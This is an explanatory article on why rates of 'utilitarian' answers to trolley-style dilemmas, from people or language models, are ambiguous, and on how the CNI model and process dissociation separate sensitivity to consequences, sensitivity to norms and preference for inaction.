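# What "utilitarian" verdicts from language models show: separating sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and preference for inaction

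## Why a rate of sacrificial choices is ambiguous

A sacrificial dilemma is an imagined case in which someone can save several people only by harming one. Philosophers invented the best-known examples, psychologists turned them into experiments, and computer scientists now put them to large language models. A *sacrificial choice* is a decision to accept the harm, which breaks a norm against harming people but does more good than harm overall. A *sacrificial rate* is the share of such dilemmas in which a person or a model makes that choice.

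The rate of sacrificial choices is weaker evidence of a moral outlook than it seems, because quite different ways of deciding can produce the same rate. Researchers commonly read a high rate as a sign of utilitarian thinking and a low one as a sign of deontological thinking. Utilitarianism is the view that people should do whatever produces the most total welfare, counting everyone's equally. Deontology is a family of views on which rules, rights and duties can forbid an act even when it would have the best results.

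### The switch and the footbridge

The first of the two standard dilemmas began as an aside in a paper about abortion. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one. She compared him with a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by having an innocent man executed. This also exchanges one life for five, but most people find it appalling. Foot argued that the cases differ because the driver must injure somebody, and so should injure as few people as possible, while the judge would be injuring one man to help others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help.

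In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) gives the decision to a bystander because the driver has fainted. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the bystander can throw a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one. Psychologists usually mean this version when they refer to the *switch dilemma*. The change from driver to bystander matters because Foot's driver kills five people by failing to steer, whereas a bystander who leaves the switch alone only lets five people die. Doing nothing therefore has some moral appeal of its own in Thomson's version.

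In the *footbridge dilemma*, also Thomson's, the trolley is again heading for five people, but there is no lever. You are standing on a bridge over the track beside a large stranger, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path so that his body blocks it. The numbers are the same as before, but most people accept pulling the lever and most reject pushing the man. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, describe this result as well replicated.

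### How the answers got their labels

Neither philosopher meant these cases as a test of who is a utilitarian. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, points out that the cases arose as a puzzle within deontological ethics, among people who assumed that utilitarianism was false. Psychologists added the labels later. Kahane traces their spread to a 2001 brain-imaging study by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues, which drew so much attention that other laboratories adopted its dilemmas. Some of those dilemmas fitted the labels badly. For example, one asked whether it was appropriate to murder an annoying architect, which no utilitarian would recommend.

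Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene calls a judgment "characteristically" consequentialist if it favours a conclusion that consequentialists can easily justify, and characteristically deontological if it favours one that deontologists can easily justify. These labels depend only on the answer, whoever gives it. Greene's example is Thomson, a deontologist who makes a characteristically consequentialist judgment when she says that it is all right to turn the trolley.

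Greene went on to argue that consequentialist answers come from something closer to deliberate reasoning and deontological ones from emotional alarm. A second imaging study by Greene's group, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), already described difficult dilemmas as ones in which "utilitarian values" require a personal moral violation. In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015), Kahane, Everett and colleagues found that it was by then widely assumed that anyone who endorsed the sacrifice was expressing an impartial concern for the greater good.

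Studies of language models adopted both the dilemmas and the vocabulary. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, report that as ChatGPT's capacity grows, it gives "decisively more utilitarian answers" to the two trolley cases. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, who compared legal decisions by OpenAI's models with those of human subjects, call GPT-4 "outright utilitarian". The vocabulary also appears in titles, such as *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) and *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025). *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) uses trolley-style cases to test models' "ethical dispositions", a term that implies much more than a count of answers. Some authors are more cautious, such as Himmelreich (2026), who in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* counts every "Yes" as the utilitarian answer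 but warns that the label may overstate what a "Yes" measures.

### Two confounds

A confound is a pair of things that always vary together in a study, so researchers cannot tell which one produced the result. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) identifies two such pairs in every dilemma built like the trolley problem.

In sacrificial dilemmas, choosing the better outcome always means breaking the norm against harm. A person who agrees to push a man to his death to save five people on the track may care a great deal about the five, or may not mind killing very much. Gawronski and Ng illustrate this with psychopathy. People who score high on it make the sacrificial choice more often, probably because harming someone troubles them less rather than because they care more about other people's welfare.

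Kahane and colleagues found further evidence of this when they gave 194 American volunteers four dilemmas involving direct physical harm, including the footbridge, along with questionnaires on personality and business ethics. Endorsing the sacrifice correlated with psychopathic traits at 0.29 and with leniency towards clear misconduct, such as an executive padding an expense account, at 0.25 (0 would be no relation, 1 a perfect one). These are modest, and many people with no such traits would pull the lever or even push the man. But the correlations show that the sacrificial rate reflects something besides concern for the five.

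The other confound is that the sacrifice nearly always requires an action, such as pulling a lever or pushing someone, while keeping to the norm requires none. Baron and Goodwin (2020), who criticize Gawronski's approach, describe the standard dilemma in the same way in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*. Someone who dislikes intervening, whatever the purpose, will therefore appear to be committed to the norm.

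Gawronski and Ng bring this out by turning the footbridge case around. A man is about to fall off the bridge into the path of the trolley. If he falls he will die, and his body will save the five. You could save him by grabbing his arm. Now the norm, which tells you to rescue a man within reach, asks for an action, and the larger number of people survives only if you do nothing. Put beside the original, the reversed case separates people whom the original lumps together:

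| What guides the answer | Original case: push the man? | Reversed case: grab his arm? |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the most lives | Yes | No |
| The norm about harming or rescuing the man | No | Yes |
| Reluctance to act | No | No |
| Readiness to act | Yes | Yes |

In the original case alone, the second and third rows are identical, and so are the first and fourth. Gawronski and Ng treat the pattern of neither pushing nor grabbing as omission bias, a preference for not acting that persists when inaction leads to the opposite outcome. That preference probably has a different cause from the pattern of refusing to push but grabbing the man's arm.

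### What a high rate and a low rate can mean

A high sacrificial rate therefore has three possible explanations. The person or model may give great weight to consequences, and agree to the harm because more people survive. It may give little weight to the norm against harming, so that even ordinary concern for the people who would be saved is enough for it to agree. Or it may have little reluctance to act, and agree to most proposed interventions. These explanations can also combine, and we can't tell from the rate how much each contributes.

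A low rate is just as ambiguous. It may reflect respect for the norm, or only a reluctance to act, which would also have let the falling man fall. Indifference to how many people die would lower the rate too.

Language models may decline to answer, which human volunteers seldom do. Himmelreich asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the trolley question in the wording that Pfeffer and colleagues had used. The prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" Only 14% of the responses were "Yes", while 69% were refusals or gave no clear answer. When Himmelreich described the scenario in full, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, the share of "Yes" rose to between 99% and 100%, so the low figure had little to do with deontological scruples or any other moral view.

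On the footbridge case, by contrast, GPT-4o did answer, saying "No" at least 97% of the time under every wording. This result is ambiguous in the same way as human answers, since a model that respects the norm against killing and a model that avoids recommending drastic action would both say "No" to the push. A reversed footbridge case would help to tell them apart, but better wording of the original would not.

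The ambiguity can also hide a difference. In some experiments participants judge whether an action is acceptable, and in others they say whether they would do it. Studies that count sacrifices have found no consistent effect of the question. Gawronski and Ng pooled the experiments that compared the two questions using the CNI model, which estimates the three influences separately from responses to four kinds of dilemma. People asked what they would do were less sensitive to norms and more inclined to inaction. In a dilemma built like the trolley problem, the first shift raises the rate of sacrificial choices and the second lowers it, so researchers who count only sacrifices can easily conclude that the question makes no difference.

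Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, asked some volunteers to think about reasons before answering and others to go with their gut. In the first experiment, with 165 people, the two groups' rates of sacrificial choices did not differ significantly. But in that experiment and two more, the separate estimates showed that thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms. So equal rates are poor evidence that two groups, or two models, decide in the same way.

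### Answers, and what the answers depend on

Dale and Gawronski illustrate the problem with two participants, A and B, who both approve of pulling the lever to save five people at the cost of one. If pulling it saved only one person, A would no longer approve, but B still would. The usual scoring counts both of their original answers as utilitarian, although only A's approval depends on how many people are saved.

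If a model chooses the sacrifice in nine dilemmas out of ten, counting its answers is enough to establish that rate, provided the wording of the questions does not distort the count. The rate does not show whether the model responds to consequences if the sacrifice saves more people in every dilemma. Testing that requires varying the costs and benefits to see whether the answers change, and adding more dilemmas of the same kind does not help. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) criticizes the traditional method chiefly for leaving the meaning of the answers open, because the method varies neither the consequences nor the norms.

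In Himmelreich's tests, GPT-4o-mini answered "Yes" to the original trolley question every time, a perfect utilitarian score. It also answered "Yes" to a version that swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No". The model does not agree to everything, since it rejected the push under three of the four footbridge wordings. But its trolley answer probably did not come from comparing one death with five, because it stayed the same when its meaning was reversed.

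A claim about dependence concerns what a language model's answers depend on, not whether the model calculates, feels or cares. Gawronski and Ng likewise insist that, for people, the CNI model describes patterns across answers and makes no assumption about the mental processes behind them. This limit is an advantage when studying language models, because researchers can vary the consequences, the norm and the action in a written scenario without first settling what happens inside the model. The claims discussed from here on are of this kind.

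## How to estimate the three parameters from four kinds of dilemma

The CNI model estimates three parameters: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and preference for inaction (I). Gawronski and colleagues introduced the model in 2017 and used dilemmas with four versions each to separate the parameters. In two versions a norm prohibits the action (a *proscriptive* norm), and in the other two a norm requires it (a *prescriptive* norm). Within each pair, the benefits of acting are greater than the costs in one version and smaller in the other.

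### One student, four decisions

Gawronski and Ng illustrate the design with the immune-deficiency dilemma. In every version, you direct a hospital in a developing country, and a foreign student volunteering there has caught a rare and very contagious virus. She also has a chronic immune deficiency.

In the two prohibited-action versions, you have a drug that would stop the virus from spreading. The virus will not kill the student, but the drug's side effects will, because she has an immune deficiency. Would you give it to her? In one version, the virus is deadly to children and old people, so giving her the drug would kill one person and protect many. In the other, the virus only causes a few days of severe stomach cramps, so you would be killing her to spare others that illness.

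In the two required-action versions, the virus itself will kill the student unless she goes home for special treatment, but taking her out of quarantine may well spread it. The respondent must decide whether to take her out. If the virus only causes cramps in other people, saving her life is worth the risk. If it is deadly to children and old people, the rescue could kill more people than it saves.

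| Condition | Action | Effect of the virus on others | Consequences favour | Norm favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited action with greater benefits | Give the fatal drug | Death of children and old people | Acting | Not acting |
| Prohibited action with greater costs | Give the fatal drug | Stomach cramps | Not acting | Not acting |
| Required action with greater benefits | Take her out of quarantine | Stomach cramps | Acting | Acting |
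| Required action with greater costs | Take her out of quarantine | Death of children and old people | Not acting | Acting |

Only the top row has the structure of the trolley problem. The deadly virus is a reason to give the drug but also a reason to keep the student in quarantine, so a respondent who acts whenever the scenario sounds grave will not appear sensitive to consequences.

The student's fate is the same whether you kill her with the drug or let her die in quarantine. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* that they started with pairs like this, an action and an omission with the same immediate result, added wider harms and benefits, and then wrote a realistic story around them. "Norm" here therefore covers only the rules against directly harming the person at the centre of the story and in favour of directly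 protecting her, while "consequences" covers the total effect on everyone, including her.

The original set has six scenarios, each in four versions, which makes 24 dilemmas. All six scenarios draw on real controversies. The immune-deficiency dilemma is based on the case of Kent Brantly, an American doctor who caught Ebola in Liberia in 2014. Many Americans opposed his return home for treatment. The other five scenarios concern assisted suicide, an abduction, organ transplants, torture and an unapproved vaccine.

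Six answers per condition are too few to estimate the parameters reliably for one person, although researchers can pool a group's answers. Körner, Deutsch and Gawronski therefore published a set of 12 scenarios, or 48 dilemmas, in 2020. Gawronski and colleagues later checked the dilemmas one by one and recommended dropping one of the original scenarios, the abduction dilemma, because answers to it did not reliably change with the norm. That leaves 11 scenarios, or 44 dilemmas.

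### From a tree to four equations

The CNI model is a *multinomial processing tree*, a statistical model that represents each answer as the end of a path through a series of forks.

At the first fork, consequences determine the answer with probability C. The answer is then to act if the benefits are greater than the costs and not to act if the costs are greater. With probability 1−C, the path continues to a second fork, where the norm determines the answer with probability N. The answer is then to act if the norm requires the action and not to act if the norm prohibits it.

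The remaining answers, a share of (1−C)(1−N), go to a third step, where the content of the dilemma no longer matters. The answer is inaction with probability I and action with probability 1−I. *Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026) compares this last step to throwing a loaded die.

The tree has four possible paths, and each produces its own pattern of answers across the four conditions:

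| What settles the answer | Probability | Prohibited, greater benefits | Prohibited, greater costs | Required, greater benefits | Required, greater costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | C | Act | Don't act | Act | Don't act |
| Norm | (1−C)N | Don't act | Don't act | Act | Act |
| Preference for inaction | (1−C)(1−N)I | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |
| Preference for action | (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) | Act | Act | Act | Act |

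To find the probability of acting in a condition, go down its column and add up the probabilities of the paths marked "Act":

- Prohibited action with greater benefits: C + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I)
- Prohibited action with greater costs: (1−C)(1−N)(1−I)
- Required action with greater benefits: C + (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I)
- Required action with greater costs: (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I)

The term (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) appears in all four equations because a preference for action leads to action in every kind of dilemma. C appears as a separate term only where the benefits of acting exceed the costs, and (1−C)N only where the norm requires action.

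### Reading the parameters off the rates

Because the equations share terms, we can isolate a parameter by subtracting one equation from another. The equations for the two prohibited-action conditions are identical except that the one with greater benefits has an additional term, C, so C is the difference between the two rates of action. The two required-action conditions also differ by C.

We can find N by changing the norm while keeping the balance of consequences fixed. The rate for required actions minus the rate for prohibited actions is (1−C)N, whether the benefits or the costs are greater. Dividing this difference by 1−C gives N. *CAN Algorithm* (Liu and Liao, 2021) sets out the same algebra.

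Suppose that a respondent acts at these rates:

| | Greater benefits | Greater costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited action | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Required action | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Going from greater costs to greater benefits raises the rate by 0.20 in both rows, so C is 0.2. Going from prohibited to required raises it by 0.40 in both columns, so N is 0.40/(1 − C) = 0.40/0.8 = 0.5.

The last parameter is I. Neither consequences nor norms settle a share (1−C)(1−N) of the answers, or 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. When a prohibited action has greater costs than benefits, consequences and norms both favor inaction, so the 0.20 rate of action there must come from a preference for action among these unsettled answers. Half of them are therefore for action and half for inaction, so I is 0.5 and the respondent has no general preference for either.

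Out of 100 answers, consequences determine 20, norms determine 40, and a coin toss determines the other 40. The sacrificial rate of 0.40 is the sum of 0.20 from consequences and 0.20 from the coin toss. So half of this respondent's apparently utilitarian answers come from coin tosses that would have led to action in any of the four conditions.

The estimate of I depends heavily on answers that go against both consequences and norms, such as killing the student, or leaving her to die, to prevent stomach cramps. Baron and Goodwin call such answers "perverse" and suspect that they come from ambiguous scenarios. Their objection bears on what the parameters mean, but whatever causes these answers, a respondent who never gives them provides no information about I.

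N is a share of only the answers that consequences don't determine. In the example N is 0.5, but norms determine only 40% of all answers. This is because the tree puts consequences at the first fork, which is a convention. If norms came first, the same four rates would give an N of 0.4 and a C of about 0.33, with I unchanged, and the tree would fit the data equally well. A C of 0.2 and an N of 0.5 therefore don't show that norms matter two and a half times as much to this respondent as consequences do.

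Comparisons between groups are less sensitive to the order of the forks. Gawronski and colleagues reanalysed their eight original studies with norms at the first fork and the abduction dilemma left out. Of 24 comparisons, 22 gave the same result, and in the other two a marginal difference became statistically significant.

Liu and Liao avoid the ordering problem by using plain differences. In their CAN algorithm, the score for consequences is the average of the two benefits-minus-costs differences, and the score for norms is the average of the two required-minus-prohibited differences, without dividing by 1−C. They replace I with the average rate of action across all four conditions. Readers can calculate these scores by hand from the four rates in a published study. The score for norms will be lower than N whenever both C and N are above zero, so results from the two methods should not be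 compared with each other.

### Fitting the model to real answers

The rates in the example agree perfectly, but real ones almost never do. The difference between greater benefits and greater costs might be 0.14 for prohibited actions and 0.10 for required ones, which gives two different estimates of C. Researchers therefore use *maximum likelihood*, in which a computer program searches for the values of C, N and I, each between 0 and 1, that make the observed answers most probable. Ng and colleagues, for example, used the free program multiTree, for which the developers of the CNI model provide a template.

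The program has four observed rates and only three unknowns, which leaves one *degree of freedom* for testing the model. If the model is right, the two benefits-minus-costs differences should be equal apart from chance. The test statistic, G², measures how far the observed counts are from the predicted ones. For each condition and each answer, you multiply the observed count by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the observed count to the predicted count, then add up the eight results and double the total.

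G² is zero when the predictions are perfect. With one degree of freedom, it exceeds 3.84 by chance alone about one time in twenty, and researchers usually take a larger value as a sign that the model does not fit.

The model would fail to fit if the rates in the example were 0.60 and 0.20 for prohibited actions and 0.80 and 0.70 for required ones. Consequences would then shift the answers by 0.40 when the action is prohibited but by only 0.10 when it is required. The program would still produce a compromise value of C, but it would not describe either pair of conditions. With 100 answers in each condition, G² would be far above 3.84.

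A good fit does not show that the forks are in the right order, because trees that differ only in that order pass or fail the test together. The test also cannot detect a difference in strength between prohibitions and requirements. If N were 0.7 for prohibitions and 0.3 for requirements, the two benefits-minus-costs differences would still both equal C. The fit would look perfect, but the single estimates of N and I would be misleading. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer argue that N does differ in this way. They can estimate the two values separately only because they also let participants skip the dilemma.

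If the rates stay the same, G² also grows in proportion to the number of answers. Researchers can easily collect thousands of answers from a language model, so even a trivial mismatch can become statistically significant. Dividing G² by the number of answers and taking the square root gives *w*, which does not grow in this way. Ng and colleagues report a *w* of 0.017 for their first experiment, which is a very small mismatch.

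To compare two groups, researchers fit the model with separate parameters for each, then refit it with one parameter, say N, held equal across the groups. If the fit becomes significantly worse, the groups differ in N. The test statistic is the increase in G², and the threshold is again 3.84.

Lu, Xie and colleagues (2022) used this procedure with Chinese participants about 19 years old in *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?*. They gave the original 24 dilemmas to 89 people who scored high on an Internet addiction questionnaire and 38 who scored low. The high scorers made the sacrificial choice 54% of the time and the low scorers 38%. Holding N equal across the groups raised G² by 16.96, while holding C or I equal raised it by only 1.31 and 2.38. This is strong evidence that the groups differed in N, which was estimated at 0.197 for the high scorers and 0.364 for the low scorers.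 There was no clear evidence that they differed in concern for outcomes or readiness to act.

### What the values look like in people

For all 127 participants together, Lu and colleagues estimated a C of 0.120, an N of 0.249 and an I of 0.451. The model fitted well, with a G² of 0.951. These figures can be checked against the simple differences. Combining the two groups gives the following rates of action, next to the rates that the fitted model predicts:

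| Condition | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited action with greater benefits | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Prohibited action with greater costs | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Required action with greater benefits | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Required action with greater costs | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The two benefits-minus-costs differences, 0.14 and 0.10, average 0.12, which matches the fitted C. The required-minus-prohibited differences average 0.22, and dividing that by 0.88 gives 0.25 for N. When the fit is this good, this arithmetic comes very close to the program's estimates.

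Lu and colleagues conclude that their participants were highly sensitive to both consequences and norms. Both estimates are certainly above zero, but "highly" is generous. A C of 0.120 means that consequences determined about 12% of the answers. Norms determined another 22%, and the remaining 66% reached the third fork, where slightly more than half ended in action.

Most of these participants were selected for their Internet use, so their values are only a rough guide to people in general. The 38 low scorers had a C of 0.090, an N of 0.364 and an I of 0.486. American data give values of similar size. Gawronski and colleagues' reanalysis estimates the parameters for 16 groups of online workers, two in each of the eight studies, using a model with norms at the first fork. After conversion to the usual order, C ranges from about 0.12 to 0.24, N from 0 to about 0.45, and I from 0.44 to 0.62.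 The group with an N of zero had been selected for high psychopathy scores.

A language model with a C of 0.4 would therefore score well above all of these groups, even though 0.4 looks modest on a scale from 0 to 1. It might still resemble some people, because individuals vary more than group averages do.

Gawronski and Ng report a study in which American online workers answered the dilemmas twice, a month apart. The workers' positions relative to one another mostly held on C and N but changed considerably on I. The correlation between the two occasions was 0.81 for C, 0.84 for N and 0.41 for I, where 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same relative position.

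Part of the problem with I is measurement error. When Gawronski and colleagues estimated the parameters separately from the odd-numbered and even-numbered dilemmas in four other studies, the reliabilities were 0.65 for C, 0.67 for N and 0.35 for I. They suggest that I is less reliable because it is at the end of the tree, and reliability tends to fall further down the tree.

This is mainly a problem for estimates about single people. In Lu and colleagues' pooled data, the 95% confidence interval for I ran from 0.425 to 0.477, which is narrower than the intervals for C and N. Researchers can reduce random variation in a language model's answers as much as they like by asking each question many times. But repetition does not add scenarios, and an estimate from thousands of answers to 12 stories may still depend a good deal on those particular stories.

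### Where the estimates break down

If a respondent always follows the consequences, the rate of action is 1 when the benefits are greater than the harms and 0 when the harms are greater, so C is 1. Every term containing N or I is multiplied by 1−C, which is now zero. All values of N and I therefore predict these rates equally well, so the data contain no information about either. Gawronski and Ng acknowledge that the fitting procedure cannot find a unique solution in this case.

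N and I become hard to estimate well before C reaches 1. When C is 0.95, the required-minus-prohibited difference is 0.05 × N. With 100 answers in each condition, a model that ignored norms would therefore differ by only five answers from one that always followed them when consequences left the answer open, and a few stray responses could move the estimate of N across most of its range. I is even harder to estimate, because at most 5% of the answers reach the third fork.

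The parameter I can also become impossible to estimate when C is moderate. If consequences and norms together account for every answer, no answers reach the third fork. For example, a respondent with rates of 0.30 and 0 for prohibited actions and 1 and 0.70 for required ones has a C of 0.3 and an N of 1, so the respondent's I cannot be estimated.

Human samples are far from these limits because so many of their answers reach the third fork. Language models can be much more uniform. In Himmelreich's tests, for instance, GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer to the trolley question every time. For a model whose C is close to 1, it is sensible to report C and the four rates and leave N and I blank. Liu and Liao's difference score would still produce a number for norms, but it would be close to zero even for a respondent who followed the norm whenever consequences didn't determine the answer.

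## Three ways to reach the same sacrificial rate, and the data that tell them apart

The respondent in the worked example has a C of 0.2, an N of 0.5 and an I of 0.5, and makes the sacrificial choice 40% of the time. Suppose this respondent is a language model whose sacrificial rate rises to 60% after an update. Under the CNI model's equations, the rise could come from raising C to about 0.467, lowering N to 0 or lowering I to 0, with the other two parameters unchanged. Many researchers would say the language model had become more utilitarian in any of these cases.

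| Model | C | N | I | Prohibited, greater benefits | Prohibited, greater costs | Required, greater benefits | Required, greater costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Consequence-sensitive | 0.467 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Norm-insensitive | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Action-prone | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

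These models would give very different advice. Suppose the rates hold for the immune-deficiency dilemma. If you ask whether to give the student a fatal drug to spare other people stomach cramps, the consequence-sensitive model agrees 13% of the time and the other two agree 40% of the time. If you ask whether to send her home for life-saving treatment when other people risk only cramps, the norm-insensitive model agrees 60% of the time and the action-prone model always agrees.

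### What each condition adds

The consequence-sensitive model can be distinguished from the other two in the condition where the action is prohibited and would do more harm than good. Its rate of agreeing to the harm falls to 0.13 there because the benefit is too small, while the rate for the other two is 0.40. With 100 answers per condition, the standard error of that difference is about 0.06, so even a small study would probably detect it.

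Questions about prohibited actions cannot separate the norm-insensitive model from the action-prone one, because both have rates of 0.60 and 0.40 in the two prohibited-action conditions. Low sensitivity to norms and readiness to act both make a respondent more willing to do something forbidden. But when a norm requires the action, the action-prone model acts more often than it did before the update, while the norm-insensitive model acts less often.

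If only one parameter has changed, the direction in which each rate moves is enough to identify it:

- A higher C raises the rate of action where the benefits are greater and lowers it where the costs are greater.
- A lower N raises the rate where a norm prohibits the action and lowers it where a norm requires the action.
- A lower I raises the rate in all four conditions.

Real changes may well be mixtures. A C of 0.3, an N of 0.3 and an I of about 0.39 also give a sacrificial rate of 60%, as do many other combinations.

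The same ambiguity arises outside matters of life and death. In *Dissociating the Multiple Psychological Processes in Everyday Moral Decision-Making*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked whether people would give their last piece of meat to a neighbour with children during a quarantine. People who say yes may care a lot about others, care little about their own interests, or agree to most requests. They used the same remedy, writing four versions of each story that separately vary whether the act helps other people and whether it helps the person doing it.

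### What a single rate allows

Let p be the sacrificial rate, which is the rate of action in the prohibited-action condition with greater benefits. The equation for that condition is

p = C + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so C is at most p. To find a second limit, subtract both sides from 1, which gives the rate of refusing the sacrifice:

1−p = (1−C) × [1 − (1−N)(1−I)]

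Since 1−C is at most 1, the part in square brackets must be at least 1−p, so (1−N)(1−I) is also at most p.

Both limits are upper limits, so C could be anything from 0 to 0.6 if p is 0.6, and anything from 0 to 0.9 if p is 0.9. A high sacrificial rate is therefore compatible with no sensitivity to consequences.

A low rate is more informative. If p is 0.1, C is at most 0.1, which is low even by human standards. (1−N)(1−I) is also at most 0.1, so N or I must be at least 0.68. We can be confident that something other than consequences is keeping the respondent from choosing the sacrifice, but we don't know whether it is the norm or a preference for inaction.

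The extremes show the same asymmetry. If p is 1, the respondent never refuses, so one of the two factors in the second equation must be zero. Either C is 1, or N and I are both 0. In the second case, the respondent acts even when consequences don't determine the response, so a perfect "utilitarian" score is possible at any value of C.

If p is 0, C must be 0 and either N or I must be 1, which means the respondent either follows the norm every time or never acts. In practice, a study can only show that p is close to 0. If the true rate were 3%, a run of 100 refusals would still happen about one time in twenty, so C could be as high as 0.03. This upper bound on C applies only to stakes like those in the dilemmas. A model that refuses to kill one person to save five might agree if the number saved were five million.

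An increase in the sacrificial rate from one model to another, however large, cannot by itself establish that C has increased. If the rate rises from 0.40 to 0.60, C was between 0 and 0.40 before and is between 0 and 0.60 now, so it may have risen by as much as 0.60 or fallen by as much as 0.40.

### Process dissociation

Psychologists had added a second condition before the CNI model existed. In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) borrowed *process dissociation* from memory research. This procedure compares cases where two influences favour the same answer with cases where they favour different answers.

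For moral dilemmas, this means comparing the two conditions in which a norm prohibits the action. Psychologists call the condition "congruent" when the action's costs exceed its benefits, because consequences and the norm both favour refusing, and "incongruent" when the benefits exceed the costs.

The method produces a "utilitarian" parameter, U, and a "deontological" parameter, D. Li, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths*, give the formulas, which in the terms used here are:

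- U = rate of refusal with greater costs − rate of refusal with greater benefits
- D = rate of refusal with greater benefits ÷ (1−U)

U is the same quantity as C, because the drop in refusals between the two conditions is also the rise in actions. D is a mixture. In the CNI model's tree, a respondent can refuse a prohibited action with greater benefits in two ways. The norm settles the answer with probability (1−C)N, and a preference for inaction settles it with probability (1−C)(1−N)I. Adding these and dividing by 1−U, which equals 1−C, gives

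D = N + (1−N)I = N + I − NI

D is the probability that the norm or a preference for inaction stops the respondent from acting when consequences do not determine the answer. A D of 0.75 could come from an N of 0.75 and an I of 0, from an N of 0 and an I of 0.75, or from an N and an I of 0.5 each.

Process dissociation, applied to the table above, correctly identifies the consequence-sensitive model, whose U rises from 0.2 to 0.467 while its D stays at 0.75. But it doesn't distinguish the norm-insensitive model from the action-prone model, since both have a U of 0.2 and a D of 0.5. A researcher would probably call both less deontological, although the action-prone model is as sensitive to norms as it was before the update.

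A low D is still useful because neither N nor I can be larger than D. Sensitivity to norms must be weak if D is 0.1, but it may be strong or absent if D is 0.9.

Lu and colleagues applied both methods to the same answers in their study of Internet use. The published rates give a D of 0.55 for people with high addiction scores and 0.67 for people with low scores. The formula gives the same figures from the fitted values of N and I. The difference in D was statistically significant, but it does not show whether the high scorers cared less about norms or were readier to act.

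When a norm required action, the high scorers acted slightly less often, at rates of 0.68 against 0.72 when the benefits were greater and 0.58 against 0.62 when the costs were greater. If they had only been readier to act, they would have acted more often in these conditions too. The lower rates fit the lower N that the CNI analysis found.

D can also rise for reasons unrelated to norms. In *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making*, a study of Chinese university students, people under more chronic stress had slightly higher D scores (p = 0.08) and no clear difference in U. According to Gawronski and Ng, the CNI analysis of the same study linked chronic stress to I but not significantly to N. The stressed students seem to have been more reluctant to act in general, although the process dissociation results alone would suggest a slightly more deontological outlook.

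Opposite changes in N and I can cancel out in D. So D, like the sacrificial rate, can fail to show the difference between asking people what they would do and asking them what is acceptable.

Gawronski and Ng also warn that general response tendencies can distort U, because process dissociation does not control for them. This distortion cannot occur if the CNI model's equations hold, because the term containing I cancels in the subtraction that gives U.

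The warning does apply if reluctance to act varies with the seriousness of the situation. Suppose a deadly virus makes people more hesitant than stomach cramps do. In the immune-deficiency dilemma, the prohibited-action version with greater benefits involves the deadly virus, so U would be too low. The required-action version with greater costs also involves the deadly virus, so the corresponding difference would be too high. The CNI model's C combines U and this second difference, so the errors would partly cancel, and a large mismatch would make the model fit poorly.

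The two methods have sometimes disagreed in ways that the algebra does not explain. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a distracting mental task lowered U and left D unchanged. Two later experiments with the CNI model found that a distracting task raised I and left C and N unchanged, even though U and C should be equal. The later experiments used a newer set of dilemmas, which may partly explain the disagreement.

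Process dissociation is still in use. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), a study of how language models affect people's moral judgments, measures those judgments with 10 congruent and 10 incongruent dilemmas. Any change in participants' D scores could come from a change in N, I or both.

### Other incomplete sets of conditions

With the consequences held fixed, the rate for required actions minus the rate for prohibited actions is (1−C)N. If that difference is 0.40, N must be at least 0.40 and C at most 0.60.

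The footbridge case can also be paired with its reversal. In the footbridge case, consequences favor acting and the norm forbids it, while in the reversal the norm requires acting and consequences favor not acting. A respondent who consistently follows either consequences or the norm acts in exactly one of the two cases, so only a general preference for action or inaction can move the sum of the two action rates away from 1. A sum above 1 means I is below 0.5, and a sum below 1 means I is above 0.5. The action-prone model's sum is 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.40, while the sum for each of the other models in the table is exactly 1.

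Any three conditions are enough to calculate all three parameters, unless the respondent is at one of the limits where a parameter can't be estimated. Testing the fit requires all four conditions.

| Conditions tested | What the rates establish |
|---|---|
| Prohibited action with greater benefits | Upper limits on C and on (1−N)(1−I) |
| Both prohibited-action conditions | C, and the combination N + I − NI |
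| Prohibited and required actions, both with greater benefits | A minimum for N and a maximum for C |
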